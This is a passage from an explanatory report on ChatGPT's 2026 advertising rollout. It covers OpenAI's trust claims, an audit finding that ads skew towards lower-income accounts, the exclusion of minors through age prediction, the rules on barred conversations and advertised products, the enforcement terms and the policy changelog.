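OpenAI justified the expansion mainly by how users had responded. When it announced the expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand on 26 March, it cited steady trust, few dismissals and improving relevance as "positive signals". On 31 August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", and that this gave it confidence to expand further. It gave no figures either time and named no threshold for stopping.

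OpenAI was well placed to measure whether ads affected trust, because in February some eligible users were in the test and others were not. It has not said whether it compared the two groups over the same weeks. If it only tracked average trust across all users, a fall among people who saw ads could have been too small to notice in the average, because many users didn't see them.

A low dismissal rate is weaker evidence. Ignoring an ad takes less effort than opening its menu and selecting "Hide ad", and some people may not notice the ads at all. The woman who told AdExchanger she had seen ads while logged out said they had not reduced her trust in ChatGPT, but that she might not have noticed them without the news coverage. The rate would also leave out people who disliked ads enough to switch to Ads-Free, pay for Plus or stop using ChatGPT.

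OpenAI also had commercial reasons to expand. Dave Dugan, its head of global ads solutions, told Digiday in May that the new countries followed "strong interest from businesses". Claire Holubowsky of the research firm Enders Analysis pointed out that the UK, Japan and Brazil had large ChatGPT audiences and high spending on online advertising. These reasons don't rule out good results on trust, but they would have favoured expansion even if the results had been mediocre.

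### Which accounts receive more ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa studied how ads were distributed among ChatGPT accounts in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in software tools that AI agents use, lists it in the proceedings of the year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) wrote *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans.

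The researchers ran what they call a sock puppet audit, setting up simulated users and recording what the system showed them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team used neighbourhood data to create 91 accounts representing different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Using 335 prompts, they ran more than 127,000 conversations, about 1,400 per account, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

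That is roughly one ad for every 35 conversations, far below the rate in Search Engine Land's test, where one in five questions produced an ad. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, since advertisers have more to sell to someone looking for a hotel than to someone who wants a poem explained.

Accounts that represented lower-income users were more likely to receive ads, whatever race they represented. The researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income. This means that the odds of receiving ads (the chance of receiving them divided by the chance of not receiving them) were about 2 per cent lower for each extra $1,000. If this effect compounds steadily across the income range, the odds are about 18 per cent lower for an account modelled on a neighbourhood $10,000 richer, and about 64 per cent lower for one $50,000 richer.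 Because 0.98 is rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from about 53 to 72 per cent.

The team found no statistically significant link between race and ad delivery, but cautioned that the sample was too small to settle the question. Retailers and information-sector companies together accounted for about 57 per cent of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a specific product, and all were clearly separate from ChatGPT's response.

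The study can't explain the income pattern, and it doesn't show that OpenAI set out to target poorer people. The simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations, some of which attracted more ads. Advertisers may have targeted particular groups or valued some groups more than others. Location could also have contributed, because OpenAI's ad system can use a person's general location and advertisers have been able to target by area since May.

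The income comparison also rests on only 91 accounts, because income varied between accounts and not within them. A few unusual accounts could therefore affect the result more than you would expect from 127,000 conversations. Each account also represented a neighbourhood average, and a real user may be much richer or poorer than their neighbours.

An audit of simulated accounts also leaves out people's choice of plan. Plus removes ads for $20 a month, and people who can't easily spare that have to accept either ads or the lower limits of Ads-Free. Among real users, OpenAI's rule on plans therefore probably shifts ads towards people with less money, in addition to any difference between eligible accounts.

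## How accounts of people under 18 are excluded

When the test began, OpenAI promised not to show ads in accounts where the user says they are under 18 or OpenAI predicts that they are. Either condition is enough, so someone who gives their age as 30 would see no ads if the age-prediction model predicts they are under 18.

The rule covers only accounts that OpenAI has identified as a minor's. A 15-year-old can still see ads if they sign up with a false age that OpenAI's age-prediction model doesn't catch, borrow a parent's account or use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI also says in its help article on ads that it uses age prediction "where available". In a country with ads but no age prediction, only the age a user gives would keep ads out of their account. The article doesn't name any such country.

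### How age prediction works

OpenAI asks new users for their age but generally accepts the age they give. It estimates users' ages instead of verifying them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

In September 2025, OpenAI published its plan for predicting users' ages, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It began rolling out the age prediction model on 20 January 2026, four days after announcing the ad test, and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. OpenAI originally intended the model to give teenagers stricter content safeguards, but in February it also used the model to decide which accounts could receive ads.

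According to OpenAI, the model combines several signals:

- the age the user gave
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the person typically uses it
- patterns of use over time
- the general topics the person discusses

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the first four signals, and OpenAI's help articles add the fifth. OpenAI has not published how much weight the model gives to each. No single signal shows whether a user is under 18. An account opened last month and used on weekday afternoons for algebra problems could belong to a 14-year-old, a parent helping with homework or a new maths teacher.

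OpenAI can repeat its age estimate, so a user who has seen ads for months may stop seeing them. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if an updated estimate suggests that an adult account belongs to a minor, the account stays active but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and OpenAI shows no ads in the account. This can happen even if the user gave an adult date of birth when signing up. OpenAI has said that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

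### How an adult can correct a mistake

An adult whom the model has taken for a minor can ask Persona, an outside identity-verification company, to confirm their age:

1. Open Settings in ChatGPT.
2. Select "Account".
3. Find "Age" and select "Verify age".
4. Follow Persona's steps.

Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is at least 18, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. An adult on Free or Go then becomes eligible for ads again. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an estimated age with OpenAI.

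In January, OpenAI wrote that adults in this position would "always have a fast, simple way" to regain full access. According to its November instructions, adults could verify their age at any time if an updated prediction had moved them out of the adult version, but others had to check whether their account offered the option. A fault in the mobile apps was also showing "Verify age" to people who couldn't use it.

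Some adults may not want to prove their age to correct a wrong prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version who felt that doing so would invade their privacy. Adults who dislike ads benefit from being wrongly classed as under 18 because they don't see any, but they also face content restrictions and some limits on features.

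### How often the model is wrong

OpenAI has published no error rates for age prediction. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, complained about this in August in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. He wanted the false-negative rate, which is the share of minors the model misclassifies as adults, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of adults it misclassifies as minors.

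The only public figure for how often the system mistakes minors for adults comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites that report, the system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12 per cent but relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

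Twelve per cent of 100 million is 12 million young people a week. Far fewer could have seen ads in March, when ads ran only in the US on the Free and Go plans. Ads have since expanded to 89 countries and the model may have improved, so the March figure is a poor guide to how many minors see ads now.

Neither source gives a false-alarm rate. To see how the two kinds of error combine, suppose that ChatGPT has 1,000 accounts on plans with ads, and that 100 of them belong to minors. Suppose also that the model misses 12 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. The 12 per cent is the Journal's figure, and the other numbers are invented.

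| Account holder | Model predicts under 18: no ads | Model predicts adult: ads possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adult | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Twelve minors can see ads and 45 adults can't. The share of adults mistaken for minors is less than half the share of minors mistaken for adults, but more adults are affected because there are nine times as many of them. About a third of the accounts without ads belong to adults.

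OpenAI could set the model to class someone as a minor on weaker evidence. If that halved the miss rate to 6 per cent and doubled the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the number of minors who could see ads would fall from 12 to six, and the number of adults who couldn't would rise from 45 to 90. OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer experience when in doubt therefore costs it some ad income, and the amount depends on how much evidence it requires.

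The example leaves out users who say they are under 18. OpenAI excludes them whatever the model predicts. If 60 of the 100 minors had given their real age and the model missed 12 per cent of the other 40, only about five could see ads. Coverage of the Journal's report doesn't make clear which group the 12 per cent describes.

OpenAI has been more cautious about these errors elsewhere. In early March, according to The Decoder, it indefinitely postponed an "Adult Mode" that would have allowed erotic chats, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical challenges. Later that month it announced ads for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ad for a meal kit is much less likely to harm a 15-year-old than an erotic chat, so OpenAI could reasonably tolerate more errors for ads, but it has not said how many it would accept.

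### A test with accounts registered as adults

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger ChatGPT's age prediction. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then posed as young adolescents. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats over seven days, both during and after school hours. The testers wrote about middle-school homework, locker combinations, summer camps and starting puberty, and some said outright that they were 13.

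None of the accounts moved into the teen version. ChatGPT's replies described the user as a minor and even gave the correct age, but this did not change how OpenAI classed the account. For the ad rule, telling OpenAI that you are under 18 therefore seems to mean entering that age in the account details. An age typed in a chat is at most one more signal for the model.

Seven days is a short test because the system relies partly on account age and patterns of use, and the model might have identified the same users as minors after a few months. The test also used too few accounts to estimate how often the model misses minors. But a user who repeatedly writes as a 13-year-old should be one of the easier cases to detect, and a real child on the Free plan would have remained eligible for ads during that week.

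OpenAI disputed the institute's wider assessment, which rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The company said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

### Ads and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the day it announced ads for 31 European countries. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections, study tools and parental controls, not a separate app. OpenAI turns it on in the accounts of users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* lists Free and paid personal plans, so Go is covered too. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported a worldwide rollout starting on 18 August, with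 full availability in Australia expected on 8 September.

The launch of ChatGPT for Teens changed little about ads. OpenAI had been adding safeguards to accounts it judged to be minors' since January and keeping ads out of them since February. The announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), does not mention ads. The exclusion appears in the help article on age prediction and in OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an undated comparison of adult and teen accounts, which states that ads "are not currently shown to teens in any tier". The word "currently", like "during our test" in the ad test's launch rule, leaves OpenAI free to show ads to teens later.

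The launch made more depend on the age a teenager gives. A 16-year-old who gives their real age now gets homework reminders and stricter content limits, and having no ads may seem a small reward for that. Torney expected teenagers to look for ways around the age estimate. Those who succeed also lose the protection from ads.

When the institute tested the exclusion directly, its testers saw no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. ChatGPT's responses did frequently recommend products, with photos, prices and links to buy. The institute did not report that anyone had paid for these recommendations. OpenAI defines ads as paid placements, so its rule does not exclude unpaid shopping links from teenagers' answers.

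The institute's main complaint about advertising was that OpenAI had made no legally binding commitment to keep ads away from teenagers. It found that promise in OpenAI's help articles but not in the company's privacy and legal documents. The criticism is fair, because a company can rewrite a help article overnight, but OpenAI has kept the exclusion through every expansion since February.

The testers also found that personalized ads and marketing measurement were on by default in the teen accounts they created. Ad personalization has no visible effect while an account carries no ads, but it could matter later. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that OpenAI removes teen protections automatically once it identifies the account holder as 18 or older. A Free user could then start seeing ads, and if personalization and memory were still on, the system could use past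 chats to choose them. OpenAI's help article on ads makes no exception for chats from before the user turned 18. The institute noted that a new California law will require these settings to be off for California teenagers.

### Logged-out users and the all-audiences rule

At launch, only logged-in adults could see ads, so a teenager could not get them by logging out. That changed in April, when OpenAI began showing ads to people without accounts. Most of the signals OpenAI has described for predicting age come from an account's history, which these users don't have.

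For logged-out users, OpenAI relies on its rule that ads must suit all audiences, which excludes mature content. According to The Keyword, the system chooses these ads from the current query alone, so a child's earlier conversations don't affect them.

The all-audiences rule protects minors less than the account rule does, because it limits what advertisers can show a child but still lets them reach one. A 14-year-old who asks for dinner recipes while logged in to a teen account sees no ad. If they log out and ask again, an ad for a meal kit can appear below the answer.

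It is also unclear which ads count as mature. In its *Ad policies* (2026), OpenAI bars some products, such as alcohol and gambling, for users of every age, but it doesn't define "all audiences" or set a separate standard for logged-out users. It allows ads for R-rated films and M-rated video games, which are meant mainly for people aged 17 and over, if neither the ad nor its landing page is explicit or graphic. Under this policy, OpenAI could class a harmless poster for a violent film as mature because of the film, or as suitable for everyone because of the picture.

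Teenagers may log out for reasons unrelated to ads. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how easily a frustrated student could get a homework answer from a logged-out session instead of working through the steps. A student who logs out to avoid the study tools also leaves their ad-free account. Torney and Radesky wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well it could detect logged-out teenagers.

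## Conversations and products barred from advertising

OpenAI's placement rules determine which conversations can carry an ad, and its content rules determine what companies can advertise. OpenAI blurred this distinction in its launch post when it wrote that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". People normally use "regulated" for products and industries, such as health insurance, rather than for conversations. The sentence covered only where ads could appear, but a reader could easily have taken it as a promise that no insurer or clinic would advertise in ChatGPT.

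### The written rules in February

OpenAI dates the first version of its *Ad policies*, which now contain both sets of rules, to March 2026. The test began on 9 February, so it ran for at least 20 days before OpenAI published the policies.

Until then, the public rules were in the launch post and the help article for users. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that OpenAI was excluding advertisers in sensitive or regulated fields, including dating, health, financial services and politics. So OpenAI had a written content rule early in the test, but no detailed public list of barred products. The help article also said ads would not appear after ChatGPT generated an image or in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

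OpenAI doesn't seem to have told advertisers much more in private. Phillip Thune, chief executive of the search analytics company Adthena, told AdExchanger that OpenAI had approached several of his clients before the launch. He said they got "no assurances" about when and where their ads would appear, beyond the promise about sensitive topics. Most declined to take part, citing the high price and the lack of data on chatbot ads.

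OpenAI did not define sensitive topics in the launch post. AdExchanger noted that the company planned to "expand responsibly" into these topics but did not describe what responsible advertising there would look like. OpenAI gave its first detailed answer in April, when it changed the placement rules.

### Conversations that can't carry ads

In the current policies, dated 20 November 2026, OpenAI divides barred conversations into brand-unsafe contexts and sensitive user contexts. Brand-unsafe contexts involve harmful or controversial subjects, such as a request for help with a phishing attack. Keeping ads out of them protects advertisers as well as users, since few companies want their name to appear below such a request. Sensitive user contexts involve personal hardship or vulnerability, where OpenAI thinks an ad could feel intrusive or inappropriate.

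OpenAI lists 19 examples of brand-unsafe contexts. For some, the subject alone rules out ads. Others depend on the kind of material in the conversation or what the user is trying to do.

| What makes the conversation brand-unsafe | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|
| Its subject | Child abuse and exploitation; serious crime and illegal goods; gambling; weapons; contentious social, cultural or identity issues; disasters, wars, terrorism and other crises |
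| The material in it | Sexual or erotic content; graphic violence; hateful or harassing content; profanity central to the content; a suicide or self-harm crisis, or content that encourages, teaches or graphically depicts self-harm |
| What the user wants to do | Get round safety controls; hack; commit fraud; pirate copyrighted work; stalk someone or expose their private information; spread fabricated claims; campaign or persuade people politically; support or plan terrorism; get instructions for, or promotion of, smoking, vaping or drinking |

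OpenAI bars ads from discussions of gambling, so none should appear with a question about the odds in roulette. For alcohol, it bars ads only from requests for instructions or promotion, so a user could see an ad after asking why winemakers use oak barrels but might not after asking for a cocktail recipe.

The policy's entry on politics is narrower than the rule in the launch post. It covers advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilization, but not a neutral question about how the US Senate passes a bill. OpenAI still tells users in its help article that ads can't appear near politics, but the policy is more detailed and probably a better guide to what the ad system does.

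OpenAI has three entries for sensitive user contexts:

- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for example when a user becomes exclusively attached to it or uses it in place of human support
- a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person
- a real person's vulnerability or serious instability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, insecure housing, serious illness, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship

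Emotional dependence may be the hardest of these to detect from one conversation. A person who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night, and to nobody else, might discuss only films and recipes. Each chat would look ordinary, and the dependence would show only in the pattern across many chats. OpenAI has not said whether its ad placement system checks for such patterns.

OpenAI decides whether a conversation belongs on either list by considering its subject, whether that subject is central, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out ads. An educational or fictional purpose does not automatically make a conversation acceptable, so a request for a gory torture scene may still rule out ads even if the scene is for a novel. OpenAI says its examples are not exhaustive and that the result depends on content and context.

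### Three invented conversations

OpenAI has not published worked examples, so the results below are a reading of its policy, not its own decisions.

Suppose a user asks which shoes would suit a first half-marathon and mentions that a sore knee stopped them running last winter. The conversation can carry ads because its subject is shopping and the sore knee, which is hardly a sensitive condition, comes up only in passing. If the user instead writes that they took up running because they have been desperately lonely since their divorce, ads should probably stop. The question is still about shoes, but the user has disclosed loneliness and relationship distress, which are both on OpenAI's list. Someone could argue, however, that the loneliness isn't central.

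**A parent's new diagnosis.** A user writes that their mother learned yesterday that she has Parkinson's disease, and asks what the next few years will be like. No ad should appear, whatever the product, because the illness is the main subject, it affects a close relative, and the user has disclosed it. It is less clear whether an ad could appear if the user later asks for a dinner recipe in the same chat. OpenAI's rule covers conversations, not single messages, and the company hasn't explained whether a conversation can become eligible again after the subject changes.

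**Dental insurance.** A user in Ohio asks ChatGPT to compare the premiums and waiting periods of two dental plans. Ads can probably appear in this conversation, even though insurance and dentistry are both regulated, because the user has disclosed no illness or hardship. An approved American insurer could advertise there. If the user adds that they have an abscess and can't afford treatment, ads should stop, because the user has now disclosed a health problem and possibly serious financial hardship.

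The dental insurance conversation would probably have had no ads in February, when the launch rule covered health in general.

### What changed in April

In the second version of its policies, published in April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. It described the new approach as "more precise" and kept its ban on ads in sensitive conversations.

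OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson explained the change in Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. She said OpenAI was not widely including ads in financial, legal or medical conversations, but might show them in limited circumstances where they made sense in context. Her examples were general questions about exercise or diet, and broad financial questions that ChatGPT might answer by recommending budgeting or financial education tools.

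These examples are milder than what OpenAI now accepts. Its list of possible US advertisers includes companies that sell mortgages, personal loans and medical tests, and their ads are most relevant to people asking about debt or symptoms. None of Christianson's examples included a legal question.

OpenAI also tightened one restriction. Marketing Brew compared the policy page with a copy saved on 29 April by the Wayback Machine, a web archive. The newer page listed "mental and personal health conversations" as a sensitive context, while the older one did not mention personal health conversations. The changelog at the end of the policies has no separate entry for this addition.

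Through the two changes, OpenAI replaced a rule mostly about subjects with one that depends more on the user's circumstances. There is a reasonable case for this. Blocking ads in every conversation about health would keep an ad for running socks away from a question about stretching, which would protect almost nobody and cost OpenAI money.

But a rule about circumstances is harder to apply and to check. Under the February wording, anyone who saw an ad below a question about health could point to a likely breach. Now they would also have to know whether the user had disclosed something sensitive, and many people don't disclose such things. A student and someone who has noticed a tremor in their own hand may both ask for the early signs of Parkinson's in the same words, and OpenAI's system would have little in that conversation to tell them apart.

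The placement rules also cover only where ads appear. In January, Senator Markey asked whether a sensitive conversation without ads could still influence the ads a user saw later, and neither list of barred contexts resolves this.

### What companies can advertise

Under the content rules, OpenAI accepts ads mainly for household and consumer goods, local services, travel and entertainment, and digital products and education. It bans or restricts everything else. In the November version of the policies, nine months after the test began, OpenAI still attributes these limits to the "initial rollout".

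Every ad must also be truthful about prices, results and affiliations, and it can't contain obscene language or slurs. It can't imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice so closely that a user might mistake it for part of the product. OpenAI applies the rules to the landing page as well as the ad, so a food delivery company can't advertise dinner and then send people to a page that sells beer.

Most of the bans have exceptions:

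| OpenAI bans ads for | It may accept ads for |
|---|---|
| Dating apps, adult companion apps, sexual services, sexual health products | Underwear and swimwear, presented as ordinary fashion |
| Drinks above 0.5% alcohol, tobacco, vaping, nicotine products | Other products, with alcohol only as an incidental reference |
| Casinos, sports betting, lotteries, games with cash prizes | Hotel stays and shows at casino resorts; games with no real-money wagers or cash prizes |
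| Cannabis, psychedelics and related equipment | Hemp clothing; creams with CBD, a hemp compound, but no THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis |
| Individual jobs and homes | Websites with listings, if neither the ad nor the landing page refers to a specific one |
| Diet pills, detox programmes, health coaching, supplements with unsupported claims | Fitness equipment, workout programmes, nutrition products, supplements widely sold by major retailers |

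OpenAI bans counterfeit goods, scams and explicit sexual or violent content without listing comparable exceptions for the products themselves.

The ban on political ads covers candidates, parties, referendums, efforts to encourage or discourage voting, and advocacy on policies such as taxes or climate. Government bodies can't advertise at all, even to provide public information. For example, a city health department can't advertise a free vaccination clinic, though a private hospital could apply to advertise its urgent care centre.

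OpenAI also prohibits ads that "meaningfully" refer to sensitive social issues, and gives immigration as an example. Yet it accepts ads from US lawyers for immigration services. This permission presumably overrides the ban, but a lawyer's ad that criticised immigration policy would probably still break the political rule.

### Health, finance and legal ads

OpenAI puts ads for health and financial services in a separate restricted group. It reviews US advertisers in these fields case by case and may ask for proof of a licence. Its detailed section on US lawyers is more permissive. There, OpenAI accepts ads from licensed professionals but may ask for proof of their licence or good standing. However, in its introduction to the content rules, OpenAI says legal ads need its approval in advance.

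| Field | Ads OpenAI may accept in the US | Ads it does not accept | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Health insurance; hospitals and urgent care; dental and eye care; medical tests; supplements; health devices and apps for consumers; cosmetic procedures that are minimally invasive; campaigns to raise awareness of a disease, if they don't argue for a policy | Unapproved products; unsupported treatment claims; experimental therapies; invasive or high-risk procedures; adult-oriented sexual health services | Generally prohibited |
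| Finance | Deposit accounts; credit cards; insurance; car loans and leases; mortgages; investing services; personal loans; payment services; financial planning; credit monitoring | Credit repair; debt settlement and debt assistance; alternative investments such as bullion | Prohibited unless OpenAI approves |
| Law | Advice, representation and other services from licensed professionals, including immigration, personal injury and document preparation | No specific services listed | Prohibited |

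ChatGPT ads now run in 89 countries, and the content rules for these fields differ sharply between the US and the other 88. For example, a dentist in Chicago can apply to advertise, but one in Toronto generally can't, even though ads have run in Canada since the spring.

Some products appear on both the ordinary and the restricted lists, and which rules apply depends mostly on the claims a company makes. A maker of fitness watches can advertise them as general wellness products, but it needs OpenAI's approval to advertise the same watches as a way of diagnosing heart problems, because that is a medical claim. Similarly, OpenAI may accept a budgeting app as an ordinary product if the app doesn't promote loans, accounts or other financial products.

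The list of health products that OpenAI may accept ads for does not include prescription medicines. Holly Dunn of the advertising agency Havas told Marketing Brew that her agency had been "pushing" OpenAI to let drug companies advertise and that she expected this to happen eventually. Meanwhile, Havas's healthcare clients were advertising on AI tools for doctors, including OpenEvidence.

Financial companies were more hesitant. OpenAI began opening the test more widely to them in May, and the share-trading company Robinhood had already run ads when Marketing Brew reported the change. Amy Winger of the agency VML described finance clients as "curious with a big dose of caution". She worried that ads in a conversation might make serious financial decisions too automatic.

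Even when OpenAI accepts a product in these fields, its ads can't reach everyone who might want it. A bank can advertise personal loans to someone comparing interest rates, but under the placement rules its ads should not reach a person who has just written that they can't pay the rent. Nor should a lawyer's ads reach someone who was arrested last night, or an urgent care centre's ads reach someone describing chest pain. These people may be the most likely to buy and the least able to shop around. Since OpenAI now accepts ads for loans and lawyers, protecting these people depends largely on how well its system recognises their situation.

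### How OpenAI reviews ads

When a company signs up to advertise, OpenAI checks that it is a legitimate business and looks for signs of fraud. OpenAI then reviews the headline, text, images and landing page of each ad the company submits. An ad appears only when the system finds a relevant conversation that meets the placement rules.

OpenAI checks ads before they can run, mostly with language models and classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories. It passes some decisions to people, depending on how serious the possible breach is and how certain the automated result is. Financial ads and others in restricted categories may need a manual review. An ad can't run if the review systems can't open its landing page.

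A company must identify itself accurately and can't hide forbidden material from reviewers or redirect users deceptively. An ad can't lead straight into a messaging chat, although a business may offer one on its website. Companies that find customers for other businesses have to disclose this before asking for personal information. For example, a website that passes people's details to insurance companies can't present itself as an insurer.

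OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) require advertising agencies to check that each client legally exists, has the licences it needs and isn't subject to sanctions. OpenAI can still do its own review and block the client.

Some advertisers want stricter limits on where their ads appear than OpenAI's general rules provide. According to its guide for advertisers, OpenAI lets those that qualify use "Negative Phrases" to set narrow restrictions based on their own brand policies. A baby-food company, for instance, might use the feature to avoid conversations about product recalls. In October, OpenAI announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it was developing new ways to understand "brand suitability", or whether a conversation suits a particular advertiser.

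### What happens after a breach

OpenAI keeps monitoring ads after approving them, using automated measurements, quality checks and user reports. If it finds a problem, it can demand changes, show the ad less often, remove it or limit the advertiser's access. It can suspend or close the account for severe, repeated or deceptive breaches.

The contract gives OpenAI more freedom than this list suggests, because it can accept or reject any campaign "in its sole discretion". It can also suspend an advertiser that "may" have broken the rules, without warning where reasonably necessary. The advertiser still owes the fees it incurred before the suspension.

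In the terms, OpenAI promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep ads away from content that breaks its advertising policies or falls into other categories selected in the campaign settings. If an ad appears near such content, the advertiser can complain in writing. OpenAI then decides whether to offer a credit or replacement advertising, and the advertiser has no other remedy for that breach.

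The terms are a contract between OpenAI and its advertisers that excludes rights for third parties. A user who saw an ad below a conversation about a parent's illness could report the ad, but couldn't use this contract to make a claim against OpenAI.

In the policies, OpenAI acknowledges that "no review system is perfect". It plans to investigate mistakes according to their severity, pause the ad in more serious cases and use what it learns to improve its checks. The policies don't include figures for how many ads OpenAI rejects or how often an ad appears in a barred conversation. Outsiders can compare the rules with those of other companies, but without such figures they can't tell how well the rules work.

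### Eight versions in nine months

OpenAI published eight versions of the policies between March and November 2026. The changelog gives a month and a short summary for each.

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March | First publication |
| 1.1 | April | End of the default block on medical, legal and financial advice conversations |
| 1.2 | May | New section on ad standards, review and enforcement |
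| 1.3 | July | New rules for advertisers; clearer lists of eligible health and finance ads and countries |
| 1.4 | August | Clearer rule on housing and job listings |
| 1.5 | August | Legal services permitted in the US |
| 1.6 | September | OpenAI's right to decline ads that conflict with its advertising principles, business interests or competitive position |
| 1.7 | November | More detail on placement rules and rules for advertisers |

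The changelog doesn't show the old wording beside the new, so Marketing Brew needed an archived copy. OpenAI describes several changes, including the one in September, as clarifications, but a clarification can greatly affect the companies it concerns.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, published on 12 August, found a contradiction in the 10 August version of the ad rules. A summary line suggested that OpenAI might approve ads for legal services, but a detailed rule further down prohibited them. Version 1.5 ended the prohibition for US lawyers later that month.

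In September, OpenAI told some partners they could no longer advertise image and audio generators that competed directly with its own tools, according to Yicai's *OpenAI切断Adobe等企业在ChatGPT投放部分竞品AI产品广告* (10 September 2026). The company had not announced the restriction or added it to the policy page.

The news surprised Adobe, which sells such products and had advertised since the start. MediaPost's *OpenAI Begins Testing ChatGPT Ads With Omnicom, WPP, Others* had reported in February that Adobe would advertise Firefly, its AI image generator, in the test. Version 1.6 of the policies followed in September, and only its changelog entry mentions OpenAI's competitive position. In the November text of the policies themselves, OpenAI reserves a wider right to refuse ads "for any reason".

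The ban on ads for OpenAI's rivals mainly protects OpenAI, although the company presents its ad policies mainly as a way of protecting users and their trust. Unlike ads for gambling or diet pills, an ad for Firefly poses no obvious danger to users, some of whom might have liked to know about an alternative to OpenAI's image generator. Still, a company can reasonably decline to advertise its rivals, and OpenAI gave up possible income by doing so.

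OpenAI never updated the launch post to match these changes. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the company had added a notice about new countries on 11 August but left the February sentence about "sensitive or regulated topics" as it was. By then, OpenAI had allowed ads in some medical, legal and financial conversations for more than three months. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, had also found ads below more than a quarter of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested. Search Engine Journal cautioned that this finding didn't prove a breach, because commercial questions about healthcare are not necessarily personal health conversations.

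OpenAI may not have felt obliged to revise the sentence, because it appears in a dated announcement and OpenAI limited it to "our test". OpenAI now tells users in the help article that ads can't appear near "personal health", which is narrower than "health" in the launch post, and that some health and financial companies may advertise. Someone who read only the launch post would still expect no ads below a comparison of dental insurance plans.

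## How an ad is chosen for a conversation

Once an account and a conversation qualify for ads, OpenAI's ad system looks for an ad that fits and decides which advertiser gets the space. At launch, OpenAI used the conversation's topic, past chats and past ad interactions to find matches, and promised to show the most relevant ad first.

The day after the launch, Battelle (2026) called the ads "harmless enough" in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats, objectives and buying models. OpenAI has since added all three, and advertisers' bids now help determine which ad a user sees.

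| Signal | OpenAI's description in February 2026 | OpenAI's current description |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Topic | Context and intent |
| Past chats and past interactions with ads | With personalization on | With personalization on |
| The ad's title, text and landing page | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The advertiser's context hints and targeting choices | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The advertiser's bid | Not mentioned | Yes |

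Some of these differences may exist only because OpenAI later disclosed more. It could hardly have matched an ad to a conversation in February without using something in the ad itself. But using the bid does change the public rule, because OpenAI had promised to rank competing ads by relevance.

Context hints are short descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords that an advertiser thinks suit its product. A meal-kit company might write "people looking for quick dinners after work". The hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. OpenAI tells advertisers in *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* that its system considers "conversational intent" instead of matching ads to simple search queries, and it recommends text that explains who a product is for and when it helps.

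Advertisers can't see which conversations their ads appeared in, according to *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study for SE Ranking (Deda, 2026). This protects users' privacy but makes it hard for an advertiser to notice that a vague hint is putting its ads in the wrong conversations.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI could also rewrite headlines, resize images, adjust links and translate text to make ads more relevant. The company can therefore edit some of the material its system uses to judge relevance.

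### The auction

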